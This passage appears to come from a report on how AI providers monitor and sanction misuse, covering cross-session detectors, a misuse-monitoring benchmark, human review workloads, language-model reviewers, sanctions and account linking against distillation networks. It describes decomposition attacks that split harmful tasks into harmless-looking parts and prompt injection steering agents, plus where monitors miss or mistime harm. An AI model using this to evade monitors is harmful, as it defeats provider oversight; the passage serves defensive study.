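On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%. Magnet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84.0%, compared with 61.0% for the single-session detector. A simpler method, which gave a language model only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history, caught 72.0% of attacks. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and only a little from counting components.

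Magnet's design suits the dual-use problem because it doesn't require anyone to guess a motive. But an innocent user can also accumulate the components of an attack. A web developer may build login forms, write password-reset emails and set up hosting, all for different clients. Suppose an attack has four components and each appears independently in 1% of the developer's sessions. The chance that all four have appeared is about 0.1% after 20 sessions and about 56% after 200. A provider could reduce the problem by letting old components expire, at the risk of missing a patient attacker.

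Isak and Dressman found that adding benign sessions to attack histories made little difference to detection, but they didn't test histories with many years of honest work in a related trade. Their study also covers only two kinds of attack, and the system can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

### Catching harm at the right moment

A monitor may correctly identify a harmful conversation but flag it at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured this by testing 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 AI agent transcripts. In each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. A monitor's first flag counts as timely only if it falls inside this window.

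The table gives results for harmful tasks that users split into harmless-looking parts. Gemma 4 was the monitor in every row, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of innocent transcripts.

| What the monitor did | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Read the whole conversation and judged the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
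| Read the whole conversation and judged the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Extracted key quotations and judged those | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

AUC is the AUROC described earlier, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last three monitors all have an AUC of about 0.95. Yet the one most accurate at timing placed its first flag inside the window only half the time, and the one with the highest AUC did so in only 17% of cases. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves.

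How much an early flag matters depends on what it does. An early flag that stops the agent can interrupt someone who hasn't done anything wrong yet. If the flag only adds the account to a review queue, an early one may be better than a timely one. In either case, a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for rare misuse.

The benchmark also includes conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. Most of the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, which makes sense for a monitor meant to stop the agent. But a refused request is still evidence for a provider assessing the user, as it was when a ChatGPT user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi.

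In prompt injection, by contrast, the harmful instruction comes from an email or web page that the agent reads, and the account holder may be the victim. On these transcripts, the monitor that judged the tasks together did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while the one that judged the agent's current action reached 0.985. A provider that banned an account because of such a flag could easily punish the wrong person, so someone would first need to trace the instruction's source.

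These results come from synthetic conversations in which a single model wrote everything, including the simulated tool results. Language models also labelled the message where the harm began, and when two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. Some of the apparent timing errors may therefore be disagreements about where the harm began.

All stateful monitoring depends on knowing which requests belong together. Safety identifiers can help with this on the API, but linking requests to one person has limits, and wrongly merging innocent users' requests can cause false blocks (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*).

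### Checking the story outside the platform

A request for marketing copy for a law firm is harmless if the firm exists. In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of accounts that wrote material for at least six firms offering to recover money for fraud victims. Investigators found web domains that didn't fit, street addresses that didn't seem to exist, and no evidence of state bar licences. Anyone could have made these checks, and together the results were much stronger evidence than the text of the adverts.

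Another company's research can also change how a provider interprets a request. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Korean-language accounts that asked, among other things, how to extract saved browser passwords, a request similar to the one at the start of this section. OpenAI placed many of their requests in the "gray zone" of dual use. But the accounts' activity overlapped with activity described in a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, and some of the accounts had also drafted phishing emails.

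OpenAI disabled the accounts but said it couldn't independently attribute them to North Korea. The users' language and active hours were consistent with North Korean hackers, but also with Korean speakers elsewhere in the region. OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in the Trellix report. The case for a ban was therefore stronger than the case for naming who ran the accounts, and OpenAI didn't need to identify the users to ban them.

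OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably based in China. One group wrote comments and made images claiming that data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely hold that view, and the posts linked to real news stories, so the content alone couldn't show that the accounts were part of an influence operation.

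Investigators uncovered the deception by matching ChatGPT's output to posts on X by accounts that were probably fake. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that discussed building believable personas and anticipating enforcement by social media platforms. Together, these facts are good evidence of a covert campaign.

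OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible. It thought the first group probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. In the second group, one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, but OpenAI couldn't tell exactly which institution the operators belonged to. It also found images that an earlier Chinese operation had shared, but judged the overlap too weak to prove a connection. This caution makes the report more credible, though outsiders can't inspect the prompts and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate about data centres.

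Investigations can also start with a tip from another platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service such as WhatsApp can see which accounts contact strangers and which ones people report, while an AI provider can see scammers drafting the messages and inventing their supposed senders.

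The ChatGPT accounts contained fake dating profiles, forged passports and legal notices, and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen. Users impersonated police officers and told people to pay fines for crimes they hadn't committed. This activity can't be explained as a lonely person using a translator, although a single romantic message could be. OpenAI banned the network and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

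The scale of the harm was harder to establish. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Scammers may exaggerate to impress their managers, so their messages are better evidence of what they were trying to do than of how well it worked.

Some of the people sending the messages may have been forced to. The accounts contained records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI said it couldn't determine each person's circumstances. Someone forced to run a scam may not want to hurt anyone, but the people receiving the messages need the same protection. That is a good reason for a fraud rule to judge conduct without requiring proof of motive.

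## Human review: queues, workload and what reviewers can see

Reviewers need time to check whether a law firm exists or read three weeks of an account's history, and a large provider has far more flags than its reviewers can read. The provider has to choose which cases go to a reviewer, in what order, and how much of the conversation reviewers are allowed to open.

### From flag to decision

Reviewers should take cases in order of severity and urgency rather than classifier score. A conversation about an attack planned for tomorrow should come before a batch of phishing emails, even if the phishing has a higher classifier score. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, scores possible abuse by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts count as a sign of intent. Petra, the freelance security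 tester, would probably rank fairly high on this scale because she asked for the same exploit five times.

The reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context and applies written criteria. In Petra's case, these might include whether the code would work against a real device and whether anything in the account shows permission to attack it. The reviewer still won't have the missing contract, but written criteria make it more likely that two people reading the same conversation will reach the same verdict.

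A reviewer at OpenAI can dismiss a flag, find a violation, escalate the case, or lower the case's priority without closing it. Lowering the priority is sensible when the evidence is weak, but in a long queue it may mean that nobody looks at the case again.

According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, trained staff typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to someone losing their account. An automated system counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could cut off access after repeated misuse.

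### Who reads which cases

At OpenAI, internal experts regularly check the general reviewers' work and retrain the reviewers when they find a pattern of mistakes. If a classifier flags a possible image of child sexual abuse, a moderator decides whether it is illegal. When a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, including those that might lead to a police referral.

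Biology cases need specialist reviewers, since a general reviewer would struggle to tell whether a fix for a failing virus culture was routine or dangerous. Specialist review can take a lot of time even when few cases need it. If 2% of a queue of 1,810 cases needed a biologist for two hours each, that would take about 72 hours, or 12% of the time needed to give every case in the queue a 20-minute general review.

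### How many reviewers the work needs

In the earlier example of three checks in a row, 1,810 of 10 million accounts reached human review. Suppose that happens every week, each case takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer has 30 productive hours a week after breaks, training and meetings. The second column of figures shows what would happen if the provider dropped the slower classifier and sent reviewers everything the faster one flagged.

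| | With the slower classifier | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases a week | 1,810 | 50,900 |
| Hours of review | 603 | 16,967 |
| Reviewers | 20 | 566 |
| Violators banned | 770 | 855 |
| Innocent users banned | 50 | 2,500 |

The 546 extra reviewers would catch 85 more violators, but they would also ban 2,450 more innocent users, because the 5% error rate on innocent accounts would apply to 50 times as many of them. So even a provider with unlimited money for reviewers would have good reason to filter the queue first.

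The staffing estimate is just as sensitive to the 20 minutes allowed per review. Ten-minute reviews would need only ten people. But if rushing doubled both of the reviewers' error rates to 10%, wrongful bans would rise from 50 to 100 a week, and reviewers would clear about 80 violators instead of about 40.

These figures are hard to compare with real teams because no major AI company appears to publish how many people review abuse flags. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from Claude models, but neither gives a headcount. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Joseph Cox, 404 Media, 2026) reports on people who read ChatGPT conversations, and *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their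 number in the hundreds. However, they do this to improve the models, so they aren't abuse reviewers.

OpenAI may soon have to disclose more about its reviewers. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists reporting on moderation teams, including their qualifications and languages, among the duties of such search engines. But the reporting template in the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) describes the staffing duty as one for "very large online platforms", so it is not certain that OpenAI's reports will cover ChatGPT's reviewers.

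OpenAI sent 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. If a person spent five minutes on each, that category alone would occupy about 14 full-time reviewers, not counting time spent on flags they dismissed. Social media companies have employed far more reviewers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a figure of about 15,000 at Facebook in the spring of 2023, for 60 billion posts a month. That is one reviewer for every 4 million monthly posts, so Facebook too relied on software for nearly all of the sorting.

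### When the queue backs up

Twenty reviewers can read 1,800 cases a week, ten fewer than arrive in the example, so the backlog would grow slowly even if nothing went wrong. Twenty-two could read 1,980. If flags double for one week, perhaps because a new jailbreak is spreading, the team of 22 ends the week with 1,640 unread cases, which delays each new case by about six days if reviewers take them in order of arrival. The team can clear only 170 cases of that backlog a week, so it needs almost ten weeks to catch up. A team of 25 would need about three weeks, though the three extra reviewers would look idle in most weeks.

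At the example's precision of 45%, the 1,640 unread cases include about 730 violators and 910 innocent users. Leaving these accounts open until review lets the violators carry on, while suspending them locks out the innocent users. Reviewing severe cases first protects against the worst outcomes but puts the whole delay on the other cases. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days, so a minor case that waited five weeks might have no conversation left to read.

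A provider can also shorten the queue by raising the threshold for review. Lykouris and Weng analyse the common social media practice of sending human reviewers only the posts that score between two thresholds. When the thresholds are fixed, reviewers fall behind in busy periods. In quiet periods they have time to spare, while software makes mistakes they could have caught on posts outside that range.

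Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to human review when the expected loss from leaving it to software outweighs the number of similar posts already waiting. If that loss is 40 units and each waiting post counts as one, the new post joins the queue when 30 similar posts are ahead of it but not when 50 are. The benefit should be greatest for posts that stay up for a long time. In their worst case, the loss grows in proportion to a post's lifetime if software works alone, but with the square root of the lifetime under their rule. If posts lasted 100 times as long, the loss could rise a hundredfold with software alone and about tenfold under the rule.

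The approach makes sense for AI accounts too, and it favours severe cases because mistakes about them do more harm. But a provider would have to guess the expected harm from mistakes about something as rare as weapons development. The model also assumes that human reviewers always discover the truth, but they wouldn't in Petra's case.

The classifier trains on reviewers' verdicts, but people review only the cases it sends them, so it gets little correction on the rest. Lykouris and Weng therefore also reserve a priority place in the queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for training the classifier, and admit these posts one at a time so that they don't crowd out urgent work.

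Reviewers also need to read users' own reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that in September 2025 OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers. CCDH is a campaign group, and its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl for the test. The test was small, and silence doesn't prove that nobody read the reports, but it leaves users unable to tell whether anyone did.

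### How far to trust a reviewer's verdict

Most research on reviewer accuracy comes from social media and online communities. *Venire* (2024), which describes a tool for community moderators, cites findings that moderators disagree with one another at "modest, but concerning rates". Usually only one moderator decides a case because nobody has time for a second opinion, so these disagreements stay hidden.

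Venire uses a model trained on past decisions to predict which cases moderators will disagree on, and sends those to a panel. Having three people review every case would raise the staff in the example from 20 to 60, but doing so only for the most contentious 10% would add about four people. In a small study, moderators using Venire resolved difficult cases more confidently, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their decisions were more accurate.

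Reviewers probably do worse work when they are tired. *Power Echoes* (2026) summarises earlier research on online communities in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment. Moderators may also concentrate on some kinds of harmful content and become less sensitive to others. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that social media moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift. But a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each case would read about 18 a day, so fatigue is more likely to come from long, difficult reading than from speed.

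Reviewers also tend to accept automated judgements, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The participants weren't investigating abuse, but reviewers face a similar temptation to accept wrong flags if they must justify every dismissal in writing but can confirm a flag with one click.

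Even moderate deference to the classifier would cause many more wrongful bans. If the reviewers in the example accepted one flag in five without judging the case, and judged the others as before, wrongful bans would rise from 50 to about 240 a week. Precision would fall from 94% to 76%, below the 80% that the earlier cost example required for a ban. A provider could reduce the problem by hiding the classifier's score until the reviewer has reached a view, and by making flags as easy to dismiss as to confirm. It could also slip known innocent cases into the queue to measure how often reviewers approve them for a ban.

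### What the work does to reviewers

Some of this material is harmful to review. Moderators who watch streams of traumatic images and videos have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, such as intrusive memories, as Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. That evidence comes from social media, but people who review suspected child abuse images for an AI company see much the same material. Fraud reviewers mostly read text that is tedious rather than harmful.

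Within AI, abuse reviewers may be most comparable to red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that red-teamers have to provoke disturbing output, document how harmful it is and then start again. Abuse reviewers don't have to think up the material, but they have to read it knowing that a real user asked for it.

Hash-matching can reduce reviewers' exposure to harmful material, because they may not need to look at an image that investigators have already catalogued. For new material, a provider can blur images or, as *HateBuffer* (2025) proposes for hate speech, alter text before a moderator sees it. Altering text can easily remove evidence, since a softened threat may no longer look like a threat. A reviewer who reads only a model's summary of a conversation also can't check whether the summary is accurate. Spreading the worst cases among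 more reviewers reduces each person's exposure but exposes more people.

### Language models as reviewers

Software already does much of the review after content is flagged. By default, Microsoft may use language models to review flagged Azure traffic, and it may bring in a person when automated review is unavailable or gives a low-confidence result on a complex case.

OpenAI made an early argument for this approach in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023). Policy experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same ones using only the written policy. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning, rewrite the unclear parts of the policy and repeat. OpenAI found this shortened the policy revision cycle from months to hours, and hoped it would spare people some distressing work. OpenAI still wanted humans to check the results and handle difficult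 cases.

A model applies a policy more consistently than 20 people would. That is an advantage when the policy is clear, but a single misunderstanding can affect every similar account at once. In 2025, *HateBuffer* described language models as not yet accurate or consistent enough for moderation. Models have improved a great deal since then, so accuracy may no longer be the main obstacle.

A harder problem is that the reviewing model may share the mistakes of the classifier that raised the flag. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even from different companies, so a more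 accurate reviewing model won't necessarily make independent mistakes.

The 60% figure doesn't translate directly to abuse review, because two models that both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly always give the same answer. The relevant question is whether they misjudge the same accounts. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging an account. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from quirks in the human ratings, since the researchers measured every model against the same ratings.

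*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge on tasks with written scoring criteria. Passing cases from the cheaper judge to a language model improved the results only slightly. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of the cheaper judge's confident errors. The study covered only two of the cheaper models and no abuse cases, but the arrangement closely resembles having a reasoning model check a classifier's flags.

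*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether both are right or both are wrong. The study paired each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepted both had to be wrong about one. A provider could similarly ask its reviewing model, in separate runs, whether an account broke a rule and whether it complied. This would catch a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads, but not one that consistently mistakes security testers for criminals.

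A related weakness of sending only uncertain cases to people is that they never see the model's confident mistakes. Suppose a language model settles 70% of the 1,810 weekly cases with high confidence. The remaining 543 need only six reviewers, but nobody checks the other 1,267. Reviewers could reread a random 5% of those in about 21 hours a week, less than one reviewer's time, which would let the provider estimate how often the model is confidently wrong. They shouldn't see the model's decision before making their own.

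### What reviewers may open

Human review can correct a mistake only if the text still exists and someone has permission to read it. On the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days to look for abuse, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Authorised employees can read flagged content and confirm or correct the classifier's decision. Google does not use these logs to train models. Keeping them for 55 days gives reviewers more time to clear a backlog than 30 days would, and lets someone recheck a case when a customer complains a month later. The drawback is that Google holds almost two months of every customer's conversations, nearly all of which involve no abuse.

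Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval for access and must use secure workstations, and only staff in the European Economic Area may read data from Azure OpenAI resources deployed there. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" for these customers, and tells them to be ready to answer its emails if they want to avoid an interruption. The customer, instead of a reviewer, then has to point out any errors. This can work well for a hospital whose compliance department knows why staff asked about poisons, but a small firm that misses the email could lose its access over an error that a reviewer would have caught.

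Amazon went furthest in avoiding human review. AWS used to describe its abuse checks on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or outputs. Most models on Bedrock still don't require human review, but Anthropic's newest ones do. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their data to Anthropic, which would keep it for 30 days with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

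Amazon has since taken over that job. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon keeps traffic to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read it. Anthropic requires the review but doesn't receive the content. Customers that won't allow human review need an exemption to use these models. Amazon's reviewers can overrule a mistaken flag, but Anthropic's staff, who know the models best, can't examine the case and depend on Amazon to report patterns of mistakes.

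For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. This second, slower detector can overturn the classifier's false positives, but it can't find what the classifier missed because AWS has already discarded the unflagged text. No human reviewer is there to catch mistakes that both detectors make.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its 30-day data retention requirement for business customers after they objected that it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. Under its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own staff do any human review by default. At an honest company, they could correct errors better than any outside reviewer. If Petra had been working inside the router manufacturer,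 a colleague could have confirmed with one phone call that the company had hired her to attack its device. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can also choose fully automated review, but then no colleague would check whether her work was authorized.

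## Choosing a sanction and making it hold

A reviewer who thinks an account is probably abusive has to choose a sanction. A ban does the most harm if the reviewer is wrong, and a banned abuser may return within an hour under a new email address. Providers therefore also use milder sanctions and try to recognise people they have already banned.

### Between a warning and a ban

OpenAI's system card for Astra lists what may happen to accounts that cross its risk thresholds in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The table adds warnings to that list and orders it roughly by severity. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, which vary between products, so the last column gives plausible matches rather than the company's own rules.

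| Measure | What an innocent user loses | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Very little | Weak evidence, or a minor violation |
| Closer monitoring | Some privacy | Weak evidence of something serious |
| Invitation to apply for trusted access | Time and personal data | Professional-looking work with no sign of permission |
| Stricter refusals | Most dual-use help | Moderate evidence, where the answers themselves are the danger |
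| Loss of advanced biology or cyber capabilities | One area of work | Moderate evidence of serious harm in that area |
| Suspension | The whole service, for a time | Strong evidence, or an urgent risk that someone is investigating |
| Ban | The whole service, indefinitely | Strong evidence of serious or persistent abuse |

Some steps are milder than a warning. OpenAI may delay an API user's answer while it runs extra checks, and send nothing if the answer fails them. Users may also see a notice that their conversations have several flags for possible cybersecurity risk. OpenAI says such a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation.

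Stricter refusals suit cases where nobody can establish a motive. Astra's stricter setting refuses most of the dual-use cyber work the model would normally do, and OpenAI gives its monitors more context on accounts it considers higher risk. An innocent user can still use the model to write invoices and debug scripts. But if nobody tells them about the change, they may conclude the model has got worse and never think to complain.

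A middle option raises the standard of proof for a ban. In the earlier example, the provider could only warn or ban, and a ban required an 80% chance of guilt. Suppose the provider can also restrict cyber capabilities, which does 10 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 50 units when the user is guilty. A restriction is better than a warning when the chance of guilt is above 9/39, or about 23%, and a ban is better than a restriction only when it is above 190/210, or about 90%. The slower classifier's flags, which were right 45% of the time, would now justify a restriction. Human review was right 94% of the time, so it would still narrowly justify a ban.

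On these numbers, a reviewer who put Petra's chance of guilt at 45% should restrict her account and invite her to apply for trusted access. The invitation gives her a reason to produce her contract before anyone bans her. Trusted access wouldn't solve her whole problem, because the exploit-development tier is mostly closed to individuals. But it is OpenAI's main remedy when account-level enforcement, which it calls a "coarse tool", catches valuable defensive work.

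An urgent danger can justify a quick suspension on weaker evidence if the provider can easily reverse it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary loss of API access to the company's most cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Customers who need access back before seven days are up can contact support. A security firm wrongly suspended for a week could lose a client, but a ban would be much harder to recover from.

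### One abuser among 50,000 users

On the API, the provider also has to decide whom to punish. Suppose a company's writing assistant has 50,000 users who send an average of 20 messages a week, and one of them is writing phishing emails. If the provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent messages, the company's million weekly messages produce about 500 false flags, and the phisher's messages add 50 correct ones. Without safety identifiers, the provider sees 550 flags from one customer and can't tell that 50 of them came from the same person.

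Banning the company would stop the phisher from using this assistant, but 49,999 other people would lose it too. Even if losing it did each of them only 1 unit of harm, the ban would do 49,999 units of harm to prevent perhaps 70. A ban makes sense only if the customer is the abuser (as in the romance scam where OpenAI banned an API customer), the customer ignores repeated warnings, or the one user is extraordinarily dangerous.

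The provider could instead ask the company to deal with the problem, though the phisher would carry on until the company acted. The company knows its users' names and what else they do in its product, so it may be better able to investigate, but it may not know where to start. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers advised a customer in this position to start tagging requests with user numbers and, until it had a better solution, to reject every request that OpenAI's free moderation tool flagged. If the tool made the same errors as the provider's classifier, this stopgap would reject ten innocent messages for every phishing email.

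Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the entire account. If a provider counts flags instead of measuring their share of traffic, a large customer with ordinary users will reach the warning threshold sooner than a small one with abusive users.

With safety identifiers, the phisher is easy to find, because one identifier has 50 flags and nearly all the others have none. If false flags were independent, the chance that any innocent user would get three or more in a week would be under 1%. In practice, false flags often come in clusters, as Petra's did, so someone should still read the conversations. OpenAI says that when a customer supplies identifiers, it may suspend only the affected user's access to its cyber-capable models, after human review and warnings. If the customer doesn't supply them, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

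OpenAI can also send its warnings and deactivation notices for an identifier to the customer's support team. This is useful because the team may know something OpenAI doesn't, such as that the user runs phishing drills for a bank.

Adding identifiers takes the customer more work than changing a single setting, because they don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. A company that adds them to its text requests has to add them separately to image requests and to each voice session. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI suggests sending a session ID, but a blocked visitor may be able to return by starting a new session. OpenAI also advises customers to make users register, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces risk further. The company can use these checks to keep the phisher out for longer, but all 50,000 users would have to go through them.

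Even with good identifiers, a customer's whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI may also stop individual suspicious requests, sometimes partway through an answer.

### When a whole organisation loses access

Organisation-wide action has gone wrong in chat products too. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine fintech company, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). Employees lost access to important workflows and data. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours, following a public complaint, and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive.

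The same month, an American agricultural technology firm lost the accounts of all 110 employees, according to Index.vn's *Anthropic suspends all 110 company accounts without warning*. The firm reported in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that it had a separate API account with the same administrators. The API keys kept working, and a renewal bill arrived after the suspension, but the administrators couldn't see usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses.

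This arrangement is bad even when the suspension is justified. If a thief had stolen one of the firm's API keys, the abuse could have continued at the firm's expense while the people responsible for stopping it couldn't log in. In its post, the firm also objected that an entire business could lose access because of one disgruntled employee or careless intern. The post doesn't show what triggered the ban, though its author wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites were to blame.

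Restoring access may not undo all the effects of a mistaken suspension. After a fault incorrectly suspended some users, OpenAI restored their access but still had to resolve the resulting problems with their subscriptions and credits.

Anthropic's help pages now distinguish between banned users and organisations "on hold". Members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and request a review. Banned users can still log in to export their data or delete their accounts, although the type of violation may limit what they can export. Similarly, it would be sensible to always let an administrator see usage, revoke keys and cancel payments.

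Sometimes a provider does need to ban a whole organisation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio used many throwaway organisations to reach Claude, so banning its accounts one at a time would have achieved little. An organisation created last week is less likely to be a real business than one with 110 employees and a long payment history, so a provider can reasonably demand more proof before suspending the established one.

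### How providers link accounts

Providers publish some of the clues they use to connect accounts but not how much weight they give each one, presumably because offenders could use that information to evade detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and information from other companies. In a campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In another, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

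Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI similarly found a ChatGPT account whose registered email address had also reportedly sent phishing messages. They also found that Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, had returned. Its new accounts wrote material for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before.

An email address that sends phishing messages is a strong clue that two accounts belong to the same person, because few people would share it. An internet address is often a weak clue because many people can use the same one. Suppose a university routes 2,000 ChatGPT users through a single address, and one of them promptly opens another account after OpenAI bans the first. Each account at that address has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of belonging to the banned user. If only five new accounts appeared there in the day after the ban, the chance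 for each of them is 1 in 5. If one of the five then repeats the old account's unusual requests, the link becomes fairly convincing.

Payment cards and devices fall in between. A household may share a laptop, and a small firm may pay for ten employees with one card. Banning everyone on that card for one employee's abuse would wrongly punish the other nine, unless they took part in it.

Linking also repeats any mistake in the original ban. If 94% of original bans are correct and 90% of links correctly identify the same person, only about 85% of linked bans are right, assuming the errors are independent. That is below the 90% standard from the cost example, so the provider should usually investigate a linked account before banning it. In Petra's case, the link would be accurate because both accounts are hers, but she would lose her bookkeeping because of a misunderstanding about a router.

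Sometimes the account holder is a victim. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, used one stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity appeared to come from the company that owned the key. Revoking the key would stop the hackers without cutting off the company.

An identity check can be a useful step before banning an account over a suspicious link to another account. When Anthropic sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can ask users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. The same check would let a banned user's flatmate show that they are a different person, if they have a document the provider accepts.

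### Thousands of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's outputs. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell the access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

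Anthropic's September report gives later figures. The periods differ, and the account numbers don't always cover the whole campaign.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
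| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten of those days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some of these accounts would have been easy to miss individually. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many people use a chatbot more than that. Real people also wrote the requests, because Moonshot was silently forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as those of its Kimi model. At Alibaba's peak, by contrast, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account.

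A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic therefore tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organisation and act against them together. This should work better than banning them one by one, though it didn't stop Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a correct ban on a pool may affect customers unconnected to the targeted organisation.

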